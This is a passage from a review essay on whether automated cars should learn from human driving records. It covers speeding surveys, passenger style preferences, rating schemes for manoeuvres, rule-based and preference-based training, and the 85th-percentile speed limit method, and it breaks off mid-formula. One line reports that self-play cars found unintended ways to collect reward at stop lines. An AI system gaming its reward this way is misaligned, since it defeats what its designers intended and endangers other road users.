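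The results for speeding are less clear. Among respondents, 72% supported requiring people convicted of serious speeding offences to use a device that keeps them within the limit, 59% supported requiring a speed warning in all new cars, and 47% supported using cameras to ticket drivers more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets. Support may fall as a measure becomes more likely to cost the respondent money. But some people dislike cameras for other reasons, such as privacy, so opposing cameras does not necessarily mean opposing the limit. These results don't establish whether a driver should do 36 mph in a 30 mph zone, which is too little over the limit for the cameras to ticket.

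The AA's British poll included a question closer to this one, and most respondents accepted up to 4 mph over the limit in a 30 mph zone. Many British drivers therefore seem to endorse a slightly looser standard than the legal one on such a street, though 36 mph would still exceed it. Support for cameras was also higher in the RAC's British survey than among the Americans, but the roads and types of camera differ too much for a fair comparison.

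### Rules for other people

People may break rules they support partly because they think the rules are mainly for others. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 78% of drivers said they were safer than other drivers and 1% said they were less safe. About 91% said other drivers in their neighbourhood drove too fast on freeways at least sometimes, far more than the 48% who admitted going 15 mph over the limit, although a respondent who saw only one or two fast drivers could reasonably answer "sometimes".

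After allowing for age, gender, education and region, Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who considered themselves more skilful than others were more likely to have repeatedly gone 15 mph over the limit on freeways, run red lights, or followed closely and changed lanes quickly. These drivers may sincerely believe that less able drivers need limits and that they themselves can safely go faster. But many of them overestimate how safe they are, because no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. Some might stop exempting themselves from the limits if they knew how they compared with others.

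Drivers who thought risky driving was common in their neighbourhood were also more likely to speed on freeways and use a phone at the wheel. Zhang and Steinbach suggest that people copy the drivers around them. If so, a descriptive norm can change how people drive without changing what they approve of. The association may also arise because people who speed assume that everybody does.

Respondents' wish to look good affects these results in opposite ways. If people hide some of their own risky driving, the true overlap between conduct and concern is larger than the table suggests. If they exaggerate how dangerous they find it, the overlap is smaller. The survey includes no recordings to show which effect is stronger.

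### How people want to be driven

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the common assumption that an automated car should copy its user's driving style. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator, on which they had to deal with slow cars, lane changes and junctions. In a later session they became passengers on parts of the same route and experienced four styles of driving:

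- their own, from the recording;
- another participant's;
- an aggressive style demonstrated for the study;
- a defensive style demonstrated for the study.

The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make it harder to recognise. After each test, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measures such as the gap to the car in front, the distance at which the driver began to brake, and the speed at junctions.

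On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. The difference was clear in two of the four tests, a lane change with a car approaching quickly from behind and a left turn at traffic lights. In a test where the car in front slowed down, they preferred, on average, a slightly more aggressive style than their own. People may therefore want more caution in some situations and less in others, which a single setting for the whole car could not provide.

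Many of the students were also wrong about how they drove. In each test, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style was actually closest. The defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they preferred, but only .40 with that of their actual style. One student riding in a car that copied their own driving remarked that it left more room than they would have.

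Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students may have first decided which style they liked and then assumed it was their own, much as most drivers assume they are safer than others. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, copying the recording would often have produced a car that its user did not like best.

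The evidence is weaker than the reported significance level of .012 suggests. The statistical test used about 60 comparisons from only 15 people, and one person's answers are not independent of each other. Six of the students never preferred a style other than their own. The simulator did not move, so the students could not feel hard braking, and they could choose only among four styles.

A preference for gentler driving as a passenger doesn't show that the original driving was a mistake. Passengers, unlike drivers, don't know in advance when the car is about to brake. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Someone could, without contradiction, like a one-second gap when driving and a two-second gap when somebody else is. The user of an automated car is usually closer to a passenger, so their preference as a passenger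 seems more relevant, but driving records contain no direct evidence of it.

Later research partly supports these findings. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) examined preferences for a simulated car's position in its lane. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. They also misclassified their own style and gave it mediocre ratings. Only 47% clearly noticed general differences between the styles, so about half of users may not benefit from an exact copy of their lane position. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which people wrongly believed a machine was in control, and reports that passengers trusted a defensive style more.

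*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* found that people preferred conditional automation, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over, to partial automation, which required them to intervene more. The researchers think this difference in intervention was the main reason. Because the conditionally automated car changed lanes quite differently from the way people did themselves, the result is evidence that a car's style doesn't have to match the driver's, though not that people prefer a different one.

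In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) read the literature differently. They say studies agree that copying the user's style has benefits, including greater comfort, and they ask whether those benefits depend on the road, weather, traffic and the user's trust in the car. Their participants read about a character in an automated car instead of riding in one, which makes it easy to compare many conditions but may tell us more about what people expect to like than about what they actually like. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because a user's own style could be better than a manufacturer's standard style without being the best available.

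Developers still treat driving records as preferences. *Drive My Way* (2026) describes a driving model that adapts to individual drivers. The paper interprets higher acceleration in a driver's record as "a more aggressive driving preference", and lower acceleration with longer gaps as a preference for safety and comfort. Evaluators could recognise individual drivers' habits in the model's driving. This is a good test of whether the model copied the habits, but it doesn't show whether the drivers wanted a car that had them. Basu and colleagues' design could test that, because each driver could ride with the copy and with a gentler version without knowing which was which.

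### Minor rules and other road users

A passenger's approval of a smooth ride is little evidence of whether the car should obey the speed limit. Robohub, a robotics website, polled its readers on speeding and reported the results in *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?* (2014). For city driving, 33% said that automated cars should never exceed the limit, and another 21% would allow only about 3 mph over. The poll is old and its respondents chose to take part, so it is weak evidence of public opinion, but it suggests that some people hold automated cars to a stricter standard than many drivers apply to themselves.

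People may also judge a breach by its reason. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Allowed to Break the Law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied public acceptance of discretionary actions, such as straddling a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass, in situations of varying urgency. Someone who approves of straddling the line may not approve of driving at 36 mph on an empty street with a 30 mph limit, where nobody else benefits. Researchers who asked only whether automated cars may ever break the law could not tell whether people approve of both.

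*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* raises a more basic objection to learning such exceptions from drivers. If a car learns that most people ignore the limit on a certain road, it will systematically ignore it too. Since elected governments are indirectly responsible for traffic rules, designers should not in effect repeal a rule because many people break it. This seems right, but the same objection applies to a designer who relies on a public opinion survey. Legislators can learn from surveys that a limit lacks support, but the surveys don't change the limit.

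Experts may put more weight on rules than ordinary drivers do. In interviews for *All things equal*, ten specialists in automated vehicles considered obeying the rules of the road paramount. They were discussing dilemmas in which the car endangers somebody whatever it does, so they might be more relaxed about driving 2 or 3 mph over the speed limit.

Other road users may want different things from an automated car than its passengers do. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), a small study, some drivers who encountered automated cars found them aggressive or hard to read. One complained that a car did not seem to know whether to accelerate or stop. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, drivers with aggressive or moderate styles felt more comfortable following a human-driven car than an automated one. Designing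 a car only to please its passengers could make both problems worse.

This evidence largely leaves out pedestrians, who have the most to lose from a car doing 36 on a residential street. Zhang and Steinbach surveyed only people aged 16 or over who had recently driven. Many of them also walk, but the survey excludes children and people who never drive. Basu and colleagues measured gaps between cars, braking and speed at junctions, and asked only the person inside the car. A passenger might rate a fast drive past a row of parked cars as comfortable even though a parent on the pavement would object.

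### Ratings of alternative manoeuvres

Waymo has collected human judgements of particular manoeuvres. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips of unusual situations that together make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each clip they used, raters first found the moment that required a driving decision. Software generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds and reduced them to about a dozen. The raters then chose three, at least one of which had to be appropriate, and scored them.

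Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. A path whose only fault is speeding would score 8, and a legal path with some unnecessary braking would score 9. Unlike the rewards fitted to motorway traffic, this system treats legality as a separate criterion. But the weights are Waymo's, so a score shows how well a trained rater thinks a path meets the company's standard, and may not reflect what the public would endorse.

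The raters also know more than the driver did, because they can watch the whole clip and see how each path would fit with what other road users went on to do. This brings their judgement closer to an informed preference, but it can make it unfair to the driver. For example, a driver who slows in case a child steps into the road may appear to have braked for nothing if the child stays on the pavement.

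To score a new path, Waymo's software compares it with the three rated ones. Near a path with a rating of s, the new path receives

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed. The software uses whichever is larger, the forward or the sideways ratio. It calculates the score at three seconds and at five, takes the best match among the three paths, averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4. At speeds above 11 m/s (25 mph), it allows 4 metres forward at three seconds and 7.2 metres at five.

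Suppose a rater gave 10 to a path that holds a steady 30 mph. A car doing 33 mph would be 4.0 metres ahead after three seconds and 6.7 metres ahead after five, and would score 9.9. A car doing 36 mph would be 8.0 and then 13.4 metres ahead, and would get the minimum score of 4 unless another rated path was closer. The method hardly distinguishes 33 mph from 30. This matters little for problems like avoiding an animal on the road, which it was designed for, but it makes the score a poor test of whether a car obeys speed limits.

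Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Poutine* that the recorded paths in Waymo's validation clips scored an average of 8.13, which is less than full marks. A model they trained to imitate recorded driving scored 8.12. These scores do not show that raters usually preferred another path to the driver's, because the raters scored only paths generated by software. A recorded path can lose points because the best of the three rated paths was itself imperfect, or because it ran between two good ones. The driver may also not have been human, since the dataset mixes manual and automated driving without labelling which is which, according to Waymo's *End-to-End Driving*.

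Xu and colleagues also compared 19 entries in a competition that used these clips. Entries whose paths were closer to the recorded ones tended to score higher under the raters' system, but the relationship was mild. One entry's paths were among the closest to the recordings, yet it scored lower than most of the others.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. It pairs paths recorded from the trained operators who drove for the nuPlan dataset with alternatives. In 663 pairs, one path stayed closer to the centre of the lane and the other made more progress. The annotator preferred the recorded path in 92% of these pairs, often because the driver had moved over slightly to pass an obstacle. In another 503 pairs, the driver made slow progress and the alternative went further without any other fault. The annotator preferred the recorded path in only 60%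 of these.

The judge usually preferred the recorded choice, but in the second group chose the alternative about two times in five. The only judge was the paper's main author, who also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. The researchers chose situations where an automatic score conflicted with the driver's choice, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary driving. The results still suggest that trained drivers are sometimes slower than an informed observer would like, although an observer outside the car takes no risk by preferring the faster path.

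Automatic scores find many more supposed improvements. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), 61% of scenes contained a path that scored higher than the recorded driver's. The formula, which *MORE* (2026) sets out, is

score = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

where NC measures the avoidance of collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC staying on the drivable area, EP progress, TTC time to collision and C comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A driver who is perfect in every other respect falls below 95 by covering less than 88% of the distance that a reference planner considers safe. Of the 45,413 recorded paths that scored below 95, all but 160 lost weighted points only on progress. The formula has no term for the speed limit, and Song and colleagues' annotator often preferred the slower path, so many of these "better" paths may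 not be ones people would approve of.

A newer version of this test includes rules about traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the recorded driver broke the same one. This is sensible when the driver left the lane to pass a parked van, as a good driver might. But it also means that software can run a red light without penalty if the recorded driver ran it.

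## Training methods that combine records with rules and ratings

Developers who don't want a car to copy everything in human driving records can change the examples it learns from, the reward it learns to pursue, or both. They can discard recordings of unlawful driving, add written rules, ask people to compare manoeuvres, or train the car without human driving records. These methods differ in which errors, habits and violations they remove, and in who decides what counts as good driving.

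### Choosing and weighting demonstrations

The simplest method is to run rule-checking software over the recordings, delete those in which the driver breaks a rule, and train a system to imitate the rest. The developer doesn't need to know whether a driver doing 36 mph in a 30 mph zone missed the sign, acted out of habit or chose to speed, because the filter removes the recording in every case. It doesn't remove errors and habits that are legal, such as braking late for a queue.

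A strict filter would discard a lot of data. In the automatic check described earlier, only 37% of recorded vehicles obeyed every rule tested. The remaining recordings would also be unusual. Suppose a driver on a road with a limit of 30 does 36 on 80 of 100 trips and 30 on the other 20, but is behind a slower car on 15 of those 20. After filtering, only five recordings show the driver keeping to 30 on a clear road. An imitation system could easily learn to associate 30 with following other cars, and it would have few examples of how to drive on an empty road.

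Developers can choose good drivers, as Motional did when it recorded trained operators for nuPlan. Choosing them by questionnaire would work less well, because the violations drivers report are only weakly related to their recorded speed. Careful drivers get into fewer emergencies, however, so their records contain fewer examples of how to handle them.

Weighting keeps every recording but makes some count for more. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, used it because drivers spend little time on the manoeuvres that matter most at traffic lights. Hard braking takes up about 1.5% of the frames in their recordings, and pulling away from rest about 2.8%. A system can therefore do both badly and still score well on average. Their software looks at what the driver did next and gives rare braking and acceleration up to 15 times the weight of ordinary driving. If hard braking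 had the full weight and everything else a weight of 1, its share of the total would rise from 1.5% to

15 × 0.015 / (15 × 0.015 + 0.985) = 19%

The researchers also trained the system to report the colour of the relevant light and the position of the stop line. With both this task and the weighting, the share of cases where the planned path wrongly crossed the line at a red light fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but unnecessary stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The reporting task alone also lowered the red-light figure to 6.8%, so the weighting may have contributed nothing to that improvement.

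Neither change specifically favours lawful driving. Recordings of a driver who brakes hard after approaching too fast get extra weight. The red-light test covers only cases where the recorded driver stayed behind the line, so a system that copied a driver through a red light would not lose points. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the records. If only five recordings show a driver at 30 on a clear road, extra weight makes the system copy those five more closely, including their accidental details.

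### Constraints from what drivers never do

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer rules from driving that is missing from the records. The analyst starts with a reward that describes what drivers want, such as reaching their destination quickly, and predicts how they would drive if nothing stopped them. If the prediction includes a lot of driving that never appears in the records, the method infers a constraint against it.

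The calculation adapts the formula of Ziebart and colleagues. For a set of constraints C, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z(C) if C allows ζ, and 0 if it does not

where R is the assumed reward and Z(C) adds up exp(R) over every trajectory that C allows. A constraint against trajectories that nobody took makes Z smaller, so the recorded ones become more probable. The method looks for the constraint that rules out the most expected driving without ruling out a single recording.

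Suppose the reward predicts that, without a speed limit, a driver would drive at 36 on 80% of trips and at 30 on the rest, but all 20 recorded trips are at 30. The probability of this record is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 95 trillion, with no constraint and 1 with a constraint against 36, so the evidence for a limit is overwhelming. But if the driver drives at 36 on the 21st trip, the record becomes impossible under the constraint, and the method has to reject the constraint.

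Scobee and Sastry say their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it; otherwise it may learn a looser one. On British 30 mph roads, 4% of cars exceed 40 mph, so a random sample of 100 cars has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If it does, the method can only infer a limit above 40 mph. A developer could delete the speeding cars first, but that requires already knowing the limit, which makes inferring it unnecessary.

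*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's problem, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that their method assumes both lawful demonstrations and a known reward. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax the first assumption so that the method could learn constraints that drivers generally respect. This would help with occasional errors, such as one driver in a thousand missing a red light, but it would not recover a rule that most drivers break, because their records look much like those from a road without the rule.

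The assumption of a known reward is also a problem. If the analyst overestimates how much drivers want to go fast, speeds that they don't care for will look forbidden. The method also treats legal and physical limits alike. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The method could also mistake the effect of a lorry's speed limiter for a rule.

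In one of their tests, they learned a reward from recordings of people walking across an empty space, then inferred an obstacle from how people walked around it. The method suits this problem well because nobody walks through an obstacle. For driving, it is probably most useful for learning unwritten norms that everyone follows.

### Ranked rules and the stopped van

A developer can write rules down instead of inferring them from driving records, but written rules can conflict. For example, a driver behind a stopped van may have to either wait indefinitely or cross a solid white line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of automated cars, handled such conflicts by ranking its rules.

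Each rule in a rulebook is a formula for how badly a stretch of driving breaks that rule, with 0 for full compliance. For a limit of 45 km/h, the formula could multiply the time spent above 45 by the largest excess. A car that has to exceed the limit for a more important reason will then do so briefly and by as little as possible. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

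Censi and colleagues give an example with a stationary vehicle and four possible paths:

| Path | Van blocks the way | Crosses the line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| Cross the line and pass with room | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| Cross the line and swing wide | No | Yes | No | Longest |

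Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. If staying in lane outranks leaving room, the car squeezes past. If the order is reversed, the car takes the shorter of the two paths that cross the line.

Now suppose the van is so wide that the automated car would hit it when squeezing past, and that a new rule at the top of the ranking forbids collisions. While another car is coming the other way, every path except staying put ends in a collision, so the automated car waits. Once the road is clear, crossing the line is the best path, because being stuck ranks as worse than crossing. The same ranking would keep the car behind a slow lorry, provided the engineers count a road as blocked only when the car cannot proceed at all.

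The law often contains this exception already. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* allows a driver to cross a solid line if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. In Germany the exception comes from the courts, which permit passing an obstacle only if it creates no additional risk. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* found two norms in the written provision on solid lines and 16 after an analysis of court decisions. A filter that used the bare rule "never cross a solid line" would therefore delete the records of every driver who passed the van lawfully, and a system trained on the remaining records would learn only from drivers who waited.

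Some researchers attach exceptions to the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. For the van, this gives the same result as a ranking. In situations nobody foresaw, a ranking still picks a path where a list of exceptions offers no help, though the path may not be one the engineers would want.

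Ranking rules can also involve serious moral choices. In one of nuTonomy's tests, researchers presented the planning software with two virtual vehicles about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s (21 mph). With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed.

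Strict rankings can be too rigid for minor rules. If the rule to leave a metre of room outranks the rule against crossing a solid line, the car will cross the line even when it is only a centimetre short. Engineers can avoid this by giving the two rules the same rank and adding up their violations with weights, but then someone has to choose the weights.

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, trained a simulated car to make this kind of exception. The car normally received a full penalty for leaving its lane, but only a tenth of that when something blocked the lane. Across 1,000 scenarios with a blocked lane, 800 of them for training, the best system usually got past the obstacle, and did better with the reduced penalty than without it. Most failures came from returning to the lane too early. However, the simulator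 signalled when the lane was blocked, and recognising when an exception applies may be the harder problem on a real road.

### Imitation followed by training on rules

Rules can also correct a system that has already learned from demonstrations. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained in two stages. The model takes a camera image, readings such as the car's speed, and a navigation instruction, and it outputs throttle and steering. In the first stage, it used about 20,000 images to learn to imitate a program driving in a simulator. The program followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.

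In the second stage, the model proposed four actions for each image. Software projected the result of each action a short way ahead and checked it against three parts of the Highway Code: adapting speed to conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Each rule that applied to the scene scored +1 if the action obeyed it and −1 if not. The reward was

R = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules obeyed − squared difference from the demonstrated action

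Training then made actions with above-average rewards more likely.

This formula determines when the model may depart from the demonstration. If one rule applies, obeying it instead of breaking it adds 2.05. Throttle runs from 0 to 1, so changing it subtracts at most 1, and obeying the rule always gives a higher total. If all three rules apply, obeying one more adds only 0.68, and a large enough change in throttle would subtract more than that.

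After imitation alone, the model failed to slow down in almost every situation where it should have given way. The researchers tried three versions of the second stage. The best one cut these failures almost to zero by the third pass through the data and kept them there, while the failure rate for the other two fluctuated between 10% and 35%. Imitation had already taught the model to choose a suitable speed in most conditions, but on icy roads it did so only 43.6% of the time. The second stage raised this to 100%. Across all three rules, compliance rose from 92.9% to 97.6%.

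Following distance hardly improved, with the model keeping a safe gap in 90% of applicable frames, up from 87%. Dagda and colleagues point out that the right gap keeps changing with what other vehicles do. Their training method may add to the difficulty. Half a second of braking at 3 m/s² widens the gap by less than 40 centimetres compared with not braking. If all four proposed actions leave the car too close, they get the same score for that rule, so the model cannot learn from that score which action was best.

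The researchers retrained the best version with one rule missing at a time to see what each rule contributed. They conclude that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it covers. But failures to give way rose almost as much without the rule on speed (to 5.4%) as without the rule on giving way (to 6.1%), so the three rules seem to depend on one another more than this conclusion suggests.

These results provide little evidence about human records, because the bad examples came from gaps in a program's instructions, such as its failure to account for ice, rather than from habits or preferences. The tests also used stored images from the simulator, so nobody has shown that the model can drive a whole route this way. The same software trained and graded the final model. If it missed a pedestrian in an image, it would not train the model to slow down, and it would not detect the error when grading.

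The study also turns advice into requirements. The Highway Code says that drivers "MUST NOT" exceed the speed limit and cites the relevant laws, but its rules on slowing for bad conditions and keeping a safe gap mostly say "should". On icy roads it recommends a gap "up to ten times greater" than the usual two seconds, which at 50 mph could mean nearly 450 metres. Because a program needs a single number for this gap, the researchers had to choose one.

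### Training on comparisons and ratings

Human judgements can take the place of written rules in the reward. If people have compared pairs of manoeuvres, a developer can give each manoeuvre a score s so that

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

This is the formula of Ziebart and colleagues applied to two options. If 84% of people prefer A, A's score is 1.66 higher than B's. Software can learn to predict such scores for new manoeuvres, and reinforcement learning can make the high-scoring ones more likely.

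Training a system in this way will remove errors and habits that raters notice and dislike, but it does not discourage those that raters share or cannot see. For example, someone watching a video may not notice whether a car is doing 30 or 33 mph. Waymo's method of scoring new paths against rated ones also barely distinguishes between these speeds, so a system rewarded with its scores would gain almost nothing by slowing from 33 to 30.

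Comparisons can also be used to adjust a ranking of written rules, as Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) did in *ScenicRules*. They put 19 rules into groups, such as safety, staying on the right part of the road, and being predictable to others, and ranked the groups. When they tested the ranking on people's preferences between pairs of paths in 92 scenes, it agreed with 80.9% of the preferences. This is close to the rate for the typical rater, who agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time.

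When the researchers chose a separate ranking for each scene, agreement rose to 86%. They seem to have chosen and tested the rankings on the same comparisons, so some of the gain may be due to chance. In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The standard ranking favoured moves such as changing lanes to give them more room, but most raters preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that raters blamed the pedestrians for coming too close. Holding course may be safer than a sudden swerve, but the raters may also have cared too little about the gap because they weren't the ones on foot. Comparisons alone can't show whether they did.

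The researchers had to leave out the rules on progress and comfort because of limits in the data. Their results therefore cannot show whether people would accept a car that breaks the speed limit to save time.

### Learning without human drivers

Self-play uses no human demonstrations. Copies of a driving program share simulated roads, and each learns by trial and error to maximize its reward while the others do the same. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) showed with their Gigaflow system that self-play can produce robust and naturalistic driving, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). Gigaflow uses one program for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, with settings that make them behave differently. In *SHRED* (2026), a later system, the designers set separate goals and rewards for each type of road user, including pedestrians.

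A program trained without human records has no human errors, habits or violations to copy. But its designers have to write the reward, and it may learn any behaviour that the reward doesn't discourage. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a system built on Gigaflow's ideas and intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. In test scenarios, its cars almost always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without colliding. However, they disregarded stop signs, and at traffic lights they found unintended ways to collect reward at the stop line.

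A car that ignores a stop sign looks the same on a recording whether a person or a program is driving. A person may have missed the sign or decided to ignore it, while the self-play car probably failed to stop because its training did not reward stopping enough. The Tartu cars also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Every other car in training was also learning to avoid collisions, but a human driver who has right of way may not brake for them.

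*SPACeR* (2025) tries to keep self-play cars closer to human behaviour by rewarding them for resembling a model trained on human driving. An earlier method by Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a small amount of human data for the same purpose. Both bring back some of what self-play had removed. In a simple version of this approach, the odds that the car does 36 instead of 30 are

human odds × exp(−penalty / w)

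where the penalty is for breaking the limit and w is the weight on resembling people. If people do 36 on 80% of trips, the human odds are 4 to 1. A penalty of 1.39w only brings the car down to speeding on half its trips. To bring it down to 1%, the penalty has to be about 6w. The designers therefore have to decide how much human speeding to tolerate when they set these two numbers, even if they never think of it in those terms.

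### When lawful driving surprises people

Driving like a person is meant to help other road users predict what the car will do. Drivers expect one another to bend some rules, so a car that never does could surprise them. *SPACeR* warns that cars trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, say that unpredictable automated cars can disrupt surrounding traffic. Neither paper measures how often strict compliance causes these problems.

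The training studies provide some indirect evidence. As Sudhakar and colleagues' system got better at stopping at red lights, it made more unnecessary stops at green ones, which a driver behind is unlikely to expect. No law requires a car to stop at a green light, so these stops were a side effect of training for compliance. The version of Dagda and colleagues' model that obeyed the rules best braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with about 30% for the other two, and might well be tiring to follow. Some of the extra braking may have been necessary, since the other versions failed to give way more often.

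To keep a rule-following car from surprising other drivers, developers can make predictability one of its rules. Chang and colleagues suggest ranking it higher at busy junctions, where hesitation can confuse people. Developers can also write the other rules more accurately. A car that waits indefinitely behind a stopped van would surprise other drivers, but British law allows it to pass when the road is clear, so an accurate rule would too.

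Neither reply covers a car that keeps to 30 on a street where most people do 36. A driver following two seconds behind should have time to adjust, but many motorway drivers leave a smaller gap, and some drivers probably do the same in town. If the car copied the usual speed, these drivers could predict it more easily, but it would be more dangerous to anyone who steps into the road.

### Who decides what counts as endorsed

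The methods differ in who has the main say over what the car treats as right.

| Method | What it removes | What can remain | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by rules | Breaches that the software detects | Lawful errors and habits | Legislators, as engineers interpret them |
| Choosing good drivers | Whatever those drivers avoid | Habits they share | Whoever picks the drivers |
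| Learning constraints | Acts that no recorded driver committed | Common violations | Drivers, any of whom can cancel a rule by breaking it |
| Ranked rules | Breaches with no higher-ranked reason | Mistakes in the ranking | Legislators for many rules, engineers for the order |
| Imitation, then rules | Many breaches of the chosen rules | Habits that no rule covers | Engineers, who choose the rules and set the numbers |
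| Ratings | What raters notice and dislike | Habits that raters share | Raters, and whoever instructs them |
| Self-play | All human errors, habits and violations | Anything the reward fails to discourage | Engineers |

Engineers have some influence in every row, even where the rules come from legislators. A law against speeding doesn't specify how many points a simulated car should lose for it. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that rules can also come from local culture or consumer expectations. If a company ranked a customer's wish to keep up with traffic above the speed limit, the car would speed because it was following its rulebook.

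Censi and colleagues, engineers themselves, objected to having this much influence. On priorities that concern safety and liability, they wrote that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects". They wanted national and global regulations to set those priorities after public debate, and manufacturers to set the rest. Their own cars used about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

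In this arrangement, driving records are still useful for lower-ranked priorities. A car could learn from local drivers how much room to leave when passing a parked vehicle, while fixed safety rules ranked above that would limit the harm from bad examples. This seems a reasonable use of records, but it does not settle where the speed limit belongs in the ranking. Censi and colleagues thought every priority below human safety was open to discussion.

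None of the seven methods involves asking the recorded drivers what they think of their own driving. If someone drives at 36 every morning where the limit is 30, but supports that limit, filtering would discard the example, constraint learning would treat it as evidence against the limit, and self-play would not use it. A developer could ask such drivers to review a few of their trips and mark what they would not want a car to copy. Their answers might be mistaken or self-flattering, but would help to distinguish what they do from what they endorse.

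## Speed limits, traffic flow and automated cars on the road

American traffic engineers have long used recorded speeds to set speed limits. They measure the speeds of vehicles with a clear road ahead, find the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed, and post a limit close to it. An automated car that matches the speed of surrounding traffic is based on a similar idea, that what most drivers do is a reasonable guide to what they should do. European regulators have spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to allow such a car.

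### The 85th-percentile rule

Suppose engineers time 200 cars on a street with a 30 mph limit and rank them from slowest to fastest. The 85th-percentile speed is the speed of the 170th car, say 38 mph. The 2009 edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal standard for American road signs, advised engineers to set a limit within 5 mph of this figure. Since American limits are normally multiples of five, the engineers could choose 35 or 40. If they chose 40, a driver who does 36 mph every morning would no longer be breaking the law.

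Supporters of setting limits near the usual speed argue that most drivers judge a road sensibly, so a limit that most of them break is probably wrong. Setting the limit this way also lets the police concentrate on the fastest drivers. Supporters expect people to obey it more readily than a lower limit, and so to travel at more similar speeds.

Setting a speed limit from the 85th percentile speed treats each recorded speed as a driver's informed and deliberate preference, and leaves out the preferences of people who walk along the street. The British speed limiter trial suggests how easily the result can change. On 30 mph roads, the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance would have rounded to 35 mph before the limiter came on and to 30 mph while it was on. An engineer using these figures would have posted two different limits for the same drivers.

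Critics also object that limits will drift upwards. A higher limit encourages some people to drive faster, the next survey finds a higher 85th-percentile speed, and engineers raise the limit again. The US National Transportation Safety Board made this objection in a 2017 study of speeding, which also found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed is the safest on every type of road.

How far limits drift depends on how drivers respond. If speeds rise by a fraction k of any increase in the limit, and engineers always post the exact 85th-percentile speed, the limit eventually rises by

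g / (1 − k)

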